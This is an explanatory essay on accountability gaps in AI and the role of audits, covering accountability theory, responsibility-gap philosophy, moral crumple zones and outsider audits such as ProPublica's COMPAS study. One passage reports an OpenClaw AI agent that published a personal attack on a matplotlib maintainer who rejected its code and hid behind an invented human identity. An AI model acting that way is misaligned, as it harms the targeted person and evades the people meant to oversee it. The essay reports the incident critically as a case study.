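# Accountability gaps in AI and the audits meant to close them

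## What accountability requires and what an audit can supply

An accountability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) arises when an AI system contributes to harm and nobody has to answer for it. The harm may be ordinary, such as a wrong score on a loan application, or severe, such as a cyberattack by criminals using a stolen model. Ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists have described such gaps since the 1990s. Their most common proposed remedy is the audit, a systematic examination of a system or an organisation. Auditors began with single systems that sort people for jobs, credit or police attention. Newer proposals also cover frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable.

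### An actor and a forum

In politics and business, accountability often means little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted a meaning that one could test. He was studying complaints that the European Union suffered from "accountability deficits", which nobody could settle while the word also covered transparency, efficiency and responsiveness. He traced the word to bookkeeping, citing William I of England, who in 1085 made property holders render a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead, but the core is still one party giving an account to another.

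Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist. A press release does not qualify, because it is addressed to no particular forum and nobody can question it. Bovens allows the obligation to explain and justify conduct to be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

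Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that a sanction must at least be possible, even if the forum never uses it, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He chose the word "consequences" over the stronger "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but still obtain redress for people.

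Andrew Kun (2025) puts it more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writing that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability". He argues that the forum must be able to request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction, and he finds all three powers in Magna Carta (1215). The charter set up a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by military force. Kun also adds a step that definitions usually leave out, in which developers update the system after the sanction, because the purpose is to improve future conduct.

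According to Kun, the political scientist Lindberg holds a narrower view, that the forum may punish only a failure to explain. On this view, an employer that gave a full and candid explanation of a discriminatory hiring tool would have met its obligation. That seems too little for the people affected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how people who contest AI systems demand remedies and institutional changes as well as explanations.

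Maranke Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, brought Bovens's definition into the study of algorithms. She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, picked out 93 as the core, and sorted their arguments by actor, forum, the relationship between the two, the account and its criteria, and the consequences. Few of the articles drew on accountability theory. Under her own definition, the people who commission a system, those who develop it and those who use it may each owe a different part of the account, to different forums, at different stages of the system's life.

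For the study of audits, her scheme needs to separate the account from the criteria for judging it, because auditors can often describe a system in detail when nobody has settled what would count as acceptable. If we also treat the relationship as made up of the other elements, five parts remain: an actor who answers, a forum to which the actor answers, an account, a standard and a consequence. An accountability gap exists wherever at least one is missing. The actor is always a person or an organisation, because a computer program has no money to lose and no reputation of its own to protect. Kun's working description is consistent with this, since the forum questions "a responsible party", although he sometimes writes as if the AI itself could be questioned and punished.

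Three neighbouring ideas cause confusion:

- **Transparency** means that information is open. Bovens regards it as a precondition, since a forum needs information, but openness alone brings no scrutiny by anyone in particular. Wieringa adds that the published workings of a system do not reveal why somebody judged it good enough to use. There must also be readers capable of criticism: *Transparent to whom* concludes that without a critical audience nobody can hold algorithms accountable.
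- **Responsibility** concerns who brought an outcome about, or had a duty to prevent it, and who deserves blame. A company can owe an account even if no individual in it is blameworthy. That matters because some philosophers argue that for certain harms by learning machines nobody can fairly be blamed. Courts and regulators often avoid the question by turning to the organisation as a whole.
- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A company can settle a claim and explain nothing. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". They reviewed 122 studies of applications that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that writers still use these terms interchangeably.

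### A rejected job application

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs at a firm that has bought a screening program from a vendor. The program gives each applicant a score, and the firm rejects everyone below a cut-off. A hundred men and sixty women get through. One of the 140 rejected women thinks her score was unfair.

If all five parts are in place, the firm and the vendor are the actors, and a court or an equal-opportunity regulator is the forum. The account covers the data behind the scores, the choice of cut-off and the pass rates. One possible standard is the "four-fifths rule" from American guidelines on employee selection, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a sign of harm. Here the rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6, well under 0.8. The consequence might be compensation, a new review of her application or an order to stop using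 the program.

Accountability requires an actor who must explain the decision. When a firm screens applicants with a vendor's score, the firm can truthfully say that the vendor built the score, and the vendor can truthfully say that the firm chose the cut-off. A applicant can complain to both companies and still get no reply from anyone who accepts responsibility for explaining the decision. Responsibility can be just as hard to assign in real arrangements. For example, pymetrics, a hiring-technology company that Kun discusses, trained its screening models on information from each client.

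If both companies admit their part but no forum has authority over them, the firm can still refuse to give her an explanation, even if it has a good one in its files. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that the public needs adequate standing in court, meaning the right to bring a case, and opportunities to contest both the actor's documents and the forum's judgements. A regulator who simply accepts the firm's paperwork would leave her little better off.

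The account can be missing even when everything else accountability requires is present, as teachers in Houston discovered. Their school district used a vendor's proprietary algorithm to rate them by their pupils' test results, and used the ratings in decisions about dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached its ratings. The teachers won in court and the district stopped using the algorithm, but according to Kun that took about a decade. A job applicant in the same position knows only that she failed, so she cannot point to a mistake in her data or show that an irrelevant detail counted against her.

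Without a standard, the regulator has the figures of 30% and 50% but no basis for calling the difference wrongful, so the applicant learns of the difference but gets no finding on it. Wieringa notes that the law sets no single acceptable level of error for algorithms, and that what is tolerable depends heavily on the use. A standard can also fail to cover the complaint. The four-fifths rule compares groups, so an acceptable ratio between men and women would not help this applicant if the program marked her down for a career break that has no bearing on the job.

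Last, the regulator finds in her favour but has no power to act on the finding. The firm keeps the program, the cut-off and the rejection unless it chooses to change course. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists how organisations respond to demands like hers: they comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse outright. If they face no consequences, they risk little by refusing.

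### Audits and the terms around them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is to provide assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The assurance level is how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves, and it depends on the work done to reach that conclusion.

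An evaluation measures what a system or organisation does, for instance by counting how many men and women pass the screening program. Verification confirms that a specific claim is true, such as the vendor's claim that the program never receives an applicant's sex as an input. An audit may contain both. Verification on its own can be nearly useless, since a company can always claim very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that says only that it thought about safety before release. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

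An impact assessment usually comes earlier than an audit, before the firm buys the program, and forecasts whom the program will affect and how. These forecasts are always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every way a system will be used. They also produce no accountability unless somebody with the power to demand changes receives them.

Audits differ in who performs them, and the terms for each kind vary across the literature. Under the convention in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a company that examines its own products performs a first-party audit. A customer or other party to a contract, or someone that party hires, performs a second-party audit, typically to check whether the supplier has kept to the contract. Third-party auditors are ostensibly independent and usually work to an existing standard. Journalists, academics and non-profit groups have exposed serious faults in AI systems,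 but their work is not auditing under this convention.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) does count such work, but it defines the other categories differently. It classes any contractor of the developer, including the big accountancy firms, as a second-party auditor, and only an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer as a third party. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classes even a different team within the same company as second-party.

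If the vendor of the screening program hires a consultancy to examine it, the consultancy could count as a third party under the 2022 definition but not under the no-contract rule. That rule would also disqualify most outsiders who get access to a frontier developer's non-public information because, as Brundage and colleagues report, developers typically grant that access under individually negotiated contracts. All the definitions depend on the auditor's tie to the organisation. In plain usage, an organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, a contractor or customer with ties to it conducts a second-party audit, and an independent outsider conducts a third-party audit. Whether a particular outsider is independent must be established case by case.

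Access is a separate matter from independence. It comes in three broad degrees:

| Access | What the auditor of an AI model can see | What that could mean for the screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare the results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, raw output values or samples of internal logs | Also see the raw scores and logs behind the pass or fail |
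| White-box | The full internals, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its training data | Also check whether past hiring records carried a bias into the model |

Insiders generally see more of a system than outsiders do, but they are less credible because they have an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues find that most third-party evaluations of AI models still rely on black-box access. In the job applicant's case, such access could be enough to show that women fail more often than men, but perhaps not why.

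### Evidence without enforcement

Kun cites the audit of pymetrics as an example of good accountability. In 2020 Wilson and colleagues examined whether the company kept its promise to screen candidates fairly, with fairness defined partly by the four-fifths rule. They checked whether pymetrics had implemented its test for the rule correctly and whether demographic data had entered the training inputs. They also checked whether an attacker could corrupt the training, whether safeguards existed against human error or manipulation, and whether any hidden assumption could undermine the fairness test. Company staff helped them with the code. The auditors agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to address any bad findings before publication, and concluded that it had passed, subject to stated qualifications.

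That account is substantial, and it came with a standard and a judgement. The audit supplied little else that accountability requires. Kun observes that the auditors reached their judgement without first debating it with the company, and that the only sanction was the announcement of the results. A candidate rejected by a pymetrics model would have learned that the company tested its models properly for differences between groups, but not why she was rejected, and the auditors could not have ordered anyone to reconsider her.

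Government auditors often have the same limits. Bovens notes that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them; parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that safety and security in frontier AI require standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies are doing so, and that audits provide the evidence. Regulators can then impose fines, courts can use the findings in a lawsuit, and insurers can charge less to companies that follow certain practices. Sometimes one body both investigates and punishes, as when the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

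Audits may still change behaviour before any of those bodies acts. Bovens observes that public officials who expect a bad verdict often adjust in advance, and an employer who knows that auditors are coming may likewise correct the cut-off beforehand. But audits have this effect only if people expect them to lead to something unwelcome. An audit that has no consequences can even make matters worse. Kun relays a warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so. A vendor could advertise its screening program as "independently audited" after a single black-box test, while a rejected applicant still had nobody to complain to.

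## Why nobody seems answerable: the first analyses, 1996 to 2019

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability. Drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it, and that accountable people step forward to answer for it. She expected computing to produce more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward, sometimes because people were honestly puzzled about the cause and sometimes because they wanted to avoid blame. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) re-examined these barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data.

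### Nissenbaum's four barriers

"Many hands" make it hard to see who caused a harm. Different teams write parts of a program, often on top of other firms' code, and the program runs alongside other software on hardware that can also fail. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. According to Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), if a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while the screen showed an error suggesting that it hadn't, and the technician then gave the patient another dose. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell who was responsible.

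Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data and the task, while others train the model, pick the version that scores best and monitor it in use. Many developers start from a model that many people at a large company have already built and trained. Bias can enter with the data and grow when developers select a model. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. They want audits at every stage of development, because an audit of only the finished product may reveal a harm but not where it began.

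Bugs are an obstacle to accountability because programmers describe them as natural hazards, for which nobody is to blame. Once a new tool routinely catches a type of error, however, leaving that error in a program looks negligent rather than unavoidable. Statistical systems bring a new version of the excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can truthfully say that they expected some errors. But people chose to accept that error rate and can be asked why. An auditor who only confirms the 94% strengthens the excuse, because the program then meets a verified specification. It would be more useful to find out who accepted the rate and which patients bear the errors.

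A newspaper headline blamed the Therac-25 overdoses on a "Computer Mistake". Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues think blaming the computer has become more tempting as developers describe their products as intelligent. They object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it makes the algorithm the accountable party.

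Where there is ownership without liability, the people responsible may be easy to identify but face few consequences. Software companies strengthened their property rights while using their licences to disclaim responsibility for harm. Some vendors also cite trade secrets when they refuse independent auditors, so the people harmed can be left with no explanation and no one held liable. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it without proof of fault. Victims would no longer need to work out which of the many people involved was at fault before getting compensation, but they might still get no explanation.

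### Matthias and machines that learn

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide people who are to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines there is nobody to find. Normally, he says, a maker specifies how a device will behave and so hands control of it to the operator. If a candle burns down the house of someone who was using it properly, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is. He thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, for three reasons:

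1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. For a growing class of actions by learning machines, neither the maker nor the operator nor anybody else has enough control.
3. Society cannot do without these machines.

If all three are true, there will be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

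Matthias spends most of his paper defending the claim about control. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect it, explain it and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, which people can probe with tests but cannot read directly. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the learning continues during use, so some errors are unavoidable however good the design. Matthias imagines adaptive lifts in an office tower that leave an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a large sum of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts' settings had changed in response to traffic in the building. A human supervisor also cannot step in when the machine works too fast or has better information.

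Matthias treats blame and liability together, but the first premise is plausible for blame and much less plausible for liability. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding that the company could have controlled the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* counts Nissenbaum among the writers who tried to turn attention from liability back to answerability.

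The second premise depends on what a person needs to control. The lift maker cannot foresee this executive's delay, but it can foresee that lifts which learn by trial and error will sometimes strand somebody, and it can program a maximum wait. Matthias considers this kind of statistical knowledge insufficient, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a particular error. That seems too strict, since we blame a driver who speeds past a school for the risk she took, even though she does not know which child she might hit. Matthias concedes part of the point in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

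That concession limits the gap to harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care over design, testing and warnings. Such harms also occur without machines that learn. Matthias's first example is a NASA technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle down a hole because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

He asserts the third premise more than he argues for it. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. He rules out checks by a human expert because these areas have no experienced pathologist. That may be a good reason to accept the risk of false diagnoses, but somebody, for instance in a health ministry, decides to accept it and can explain why. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) starts from similar limits on predicting what learning robots do, but discusses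 responsibility as something that people assign through policies they can shape.

Matthias later put more weight on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, somebody would have to take on big technology firms such as Apple and Google, as well as wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Such people have plenty of control over what they do, but no forum is strong enough to impose consequences on them.

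### A map of six concerns

By 2016 enough people had written about the ethics of algorithms for Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, to draw up a map of the field. It has six kinds of concern. Suppose an insurer uses a program to set premiums:

- The evidence may be inconclusive, because the program finds correlations and not causes.
- It may be inscrutable, because nobody can see how thousands of data points produced the price.
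- It may be misguided, because the data were flawed or biased.
- The outcome may be unfair even if the evidence is sound, for example when postcodes overlap with ethnicity and one group pays more.
- The effects may be transformative: insurers come to see customers as members of a risk profile and not as individuals.
- The harm may be hard to trace, both to its cause and to the people responsible.

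Traceability is the overarching concern, because each of the other kinds of problem raises the question of who must answer for it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept Matthias's account of lost control, but they describe a gap in which several parties might be to blame at once. They found little work on how to divide responsibility among them. When people from several disciplines build an algorithm, each group may assume the others will handle the ethics. Users add to the problem when they "hide behind the computer" and presume its output is right.

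Mittelstadt and colleagues think all these problems can be addressed in principle, with audits playing a limited part. "Auditing is a necessary precondition to verify correct functioning", they write, and it can leave a record that helps people work out later what went wrong in a bad decision. The company, a regulator or an outside researcher might do the audit. But an insurer's program can function correctly, in that it does what the insurer wanted, and still treat people unfairly, so the auditor also needs a standard of fairness from another source.

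*The Ethics of Algorithms*, an update by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, members of the same research group, kept all six concerns. It drew on 118 articles published between November 2016 and March 2020 and added proposed solutions, including audits and standard documentation for datasets, modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. Tsamados and colleagues are also warier of transparency, which can overwhelm users with information or help some of them game a system. They stress that developers can keep changing an algorithm after release, as Google does with its search engine. An auditor's findings about one version may therefore not hold for the next. They also relay a warning that companies may build complicated systems to shirk responsibility, in which case the difficulty of explaining those systems is no excuse.

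### The person nearest the accident

Sometimes the public blames the human operator of an automated system, who had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

She finds the pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots had to take over. One of them raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four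 minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Certification helped put the pilots in that position. Under American standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The certificate covers the software but not the handover, although research has found that people are bad at taking control suddenly after long periods of monitoring. When a handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so under that standard only the pilot can be at fault. An audit of an AI product could repeat this mistake by testing the model thoroughly but leaving out the employee who is supposed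 to supervise it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, might face charges. Two months later a preliminary report by federal investigators described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The modified Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software drove. The safety driver's failure to brake in time was one of several causes.

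Blame does not always fall on the operator. By the time the Therac-25 accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents, which suggests that an investigation is most useful if it produces evidence before the public has settled on a culprit. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

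### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that earlier writers had used "responsibility" for several things at once. They separate four:

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could predict or prevent |
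| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Explaining the actions of public agencies to a public forum | A government relies on private systems whose makers are harder to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | Promoting shared goals and preventing harm | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

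Matthias's gap is the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced it long before machine learning did. They think it matters because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

An audit can supply evidence about culpability, such as test results, warnings from staff, earlier incidents, and the name of whoever approved the release. This evidence shows what the company knew and what it could have changed. It cannot establish blame if the harm was unforeseeable, and a court or another forum decides whether anyone is to blame. An audit can also affect later cases, because once auditors have told a carmaker that its software confuses pedestrians with other objects, the carmaker can no longer claim ignorance.

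In the case of the doctor and her patient, auditors could measure how often the diagnostic program is right and test whether the reasons it displays match the factors that actually change its output. The doctor would then know how far to rely on it. But a high accuracy rate doesn't explain this patient's diagnosis, and an auditor cannot talk to the patient for the doctor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also consider engineers who never discuss the purpose of their work with one another. Auditors might learn from minutes and interviews that these discussions did not take place.

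Audits are probably best suited to public accountability, because information is often what is missing there. An auditor can establish who set the threshold in a benefits system, what the contract lets the agency see, and whether any official understood the vendor's choices. If the contract protects the vendor's trade secrets, the auditor may not be able to find these things out. Somebody still has to publish the findings and make a minister or agency head respond to them.

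Evidence about active responsibility is harder to obtain. An auditor can check whether engineers had training, whether anyone raised concerns and what managers did next. Motivation leaves less evidence, and staff who expect an audit can produce the right documents without caring about the harm. An audit of active responsibility can therefore show neglect more convincingly than commitment.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise people who offer a single fix. They think promoters of explainable AI tend to overlook the social and political side, and that lawyers who extend liability may leave moral practice unchanged. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", so that the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only sketch this proposal, so it remains unclear how an auditor would establish that a particular system had such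 control.

### Philosophers who deny or welcome the gap

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a handbook chapter, sorts writers on responsibility gaps into three groups: those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but are not very concerned, and those who are concerned. Those in the last group disagree about whether anyone can fill the gaps.

Daniel Tigard also doubts that new technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. People do extend it this way when a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong information. Most expect the company to explain and put things right, whether or not any employee deserves blame. But this flexibility doesn't make the practice effective, because the customer may be sure whom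 to hold responsible and still get no reply.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the pessimists to say more precisely when a gap occurs and to explain why it would be bad. The first challenge is serious for Matthias, because his gap shrinks considerably once we count responsibility for taking risks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can answer the second by pointing to the loss of incentives to prevent harm and of compensation for victims. That answer is weaker where strict liability applies, because a company that must pay for harm regardless of fault has a reason to prevent it even if nobody can be blamed.

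John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, and whoever chooses has to live with it. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. People can deceive themselves about the tragedy, bear the burden of choosing, or pass the choice and its burden to someone else. Danaher thinks passing it to a machine may do less harm, because the machine does not suffer, but only if we accept that nobody is then responsible for the choice.

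Danaher's argument is a reasonable case for sparing the doctor, but it does less to excuse the hospital, which chose the program and approved its rule for ranking patients. Even if the argument is right and removes a reason for blame, the family still has a claim to an explanation. They could accept that nobody was to blame for the death and still want to know whether the rule counted age or disability, and whether the program followed it. An audit could answer both questions.

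### Whether some unaccountability is built in

The most pessimistic recent analysis is *No One to Blame* by Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026). They object that earlier work, including that of Nissenbaum and of Cooper and colleagues, treats accountability failures as obstacles that better standards, audits and institutions can remove. They argue that in some arrangements there is nobody who could explain, accept judgement and face consequences, so accountability has "nothing to attach to". They call this constitutive unaccountability.

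The list of conditions was drawn from 15 papers and refined through 27 interviews with AI professionals: 13 technical, seven legal and seven who study AI in its social setting. The final list has 20 conditions in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as responsibility spread across a supply chain. Newer ones include AI agents that start further agents faster than anyone can follow, and people who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene. The conditions also reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems opaque, which makes them harder to oversee.

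Nguyen and colleagues then turned the list into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little human involvement. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a prominent software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It operated under an invented human identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

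The evidence supports the list better than it supports any claim about how common these conditions are. The researchers had collected the interviews for a broader project, and one of them coded all the transcripts, though the team discussed the coding. They found the papers by searching a single database for words such as "unaccountable", which favours papers by writers who already see the problem. They acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, and they assessed it from three public sources.

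Nguyen and colleagues ask when accountability is out of reach "regardless of effort", but they mean only effort within an arrangement that stays the same. They place the conditions on a scale. At one end, a company can fix unclear internal responsibilities with measures that already exist. Most conditions lie in the middle, where new rules or incentives could solve the problem but the people who benefit from the present arrangement resist them. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, where the candidate for it is an AI system, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. Nissenbaum had already made this point with her example of the bullet. If the actor is always a person or an organisation, then only the machine itself is impossible to hold to account. Nguyen and colleagues suggest assigning liability to humans regardless of fault or restricting where AI systems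 of this kind may operate.

They are right that better auditing would not be enough. No audit of OpenClaw's code could have made its unknown operator answer to the maintainer, although a rule requiring operators to register their agents might have. The interviews also showed that many people who build or run AI systems have no contact with the standards meant to guide them, a problem the 15 papers had missed. An auditor can report this problem, but somebody else has to train the staff and enforce the standards. Nguyen and colleagues identify enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck.

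Yet they offer their 20 questions to auditors, among others, for use before any harm occurs. An auditor who had applied them to the OpenClaw project beforehand could have reported that people were running unregistered agents and that nobody could switch them off centrally. That report could have protected the maintainer only if it reached someone able to keep unregistered agents off the platforms where they operated.

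## Outsiders test deployed systems, 2014 to 2019

In the early 2010s, few companies explained what their algorithms did, so researchers and journalists began to find out by testing systems already in use.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) starts with the case of SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American one, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that favoring its own flights was the point of building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Internet platforms in 2014 were under no such order and guarded their algorithms as trade secrets.

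### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" mainly from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and count the replies. Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the name. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways of studying an online platform in the same spirit:

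| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, spammers could exploit a published version, and code alone rarely reveals how a system treats people |
| User survey | Asks ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collects their results | People misremember, and without an experiment the cause of a difference is unclear |
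| Scraping | Sends the platform many automated queries | It may break the platform's terms and US computer-crime law |
| Sock puppets | Writes programs that pose as users with different characteristics | It carries the same legal risk and feeds the platform false data |
| Recruited users | Pays people, or finds volunteers, to act as testers | It costs more |

They preferred to audit with recruited users, largely for legal reasons. As they read the law, a person could be hired to act like a computer program, but a program could not act like a person, which they found absurd. They had little faith in code audits. Expert programmers had disagreed publicly about what one published part of Reddit's ranking code did, and investigators had to run data through it to find out.

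An audit of a search engine examines one company, which will probably resist, whereas a housing audit estimated discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. The best-known audits from 2014 to 2019 got around this resistance by using access that the company did not control or already sold.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the vendor, Northpointe, shared the basics of its formula shortly before publication but called the specific calculations proprietary. The reporters therefore compared the scores with what the defendants went on to do.

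ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Florida has strong open-records laws, so the reporters could obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept those assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". For 7,214 people they had enough follow-up to calculate error rates:

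| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

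ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk score. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge "unequivocally". The company's standard was predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk score to mean about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard, as the last row shows.

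Both sides could calculate correctly and still disagree, because the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 51 of 100 Black defendants and 39 of 100 white defendants will reoffend, and an improved score flags two thirds of the future reoffenders in each group, 34 Black and 26 white defendants. If two thirds of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, it must also flag 17 Black and 13 white defendants who will not. The false positive rates are then 17 of the 49 Black defendants who will not reoffend, or 35%, and 13 of the 61 white defendants who will not, or 21%.

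In general, let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *s* the share of its reoffenders whom the score flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless no one is flagged wrongly. Northpointe could have brought the rates together by raising the cut-off for Black defendants, but a flag would have indicated a different likelihood of reoffending for each race, and the score would have missed more Black reoffenders.

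Which standard is right is not a mathematical question. Defendants who would not have reoffended have good reason to care about false positives, because the county used the scores to decide whom to hold before trial, while judges have good reason to want a score that means the same thing for every defendant. ProPublica and Northpointe used different standards, and neither had the authority to impose its own. Both also measured reoffending by arrests, which partly reflect where police look for crime.

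Other researchers reused ProPublica's data and found problems with it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files, which inflated the reoffending rates but left the false positive rates largely intact. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for age, prior crimes and later reoffending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes this, because a partial reconstruction of COMPAS suggested that the score depends on age in a way ProPublica's model had missed. The article also warns that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed.

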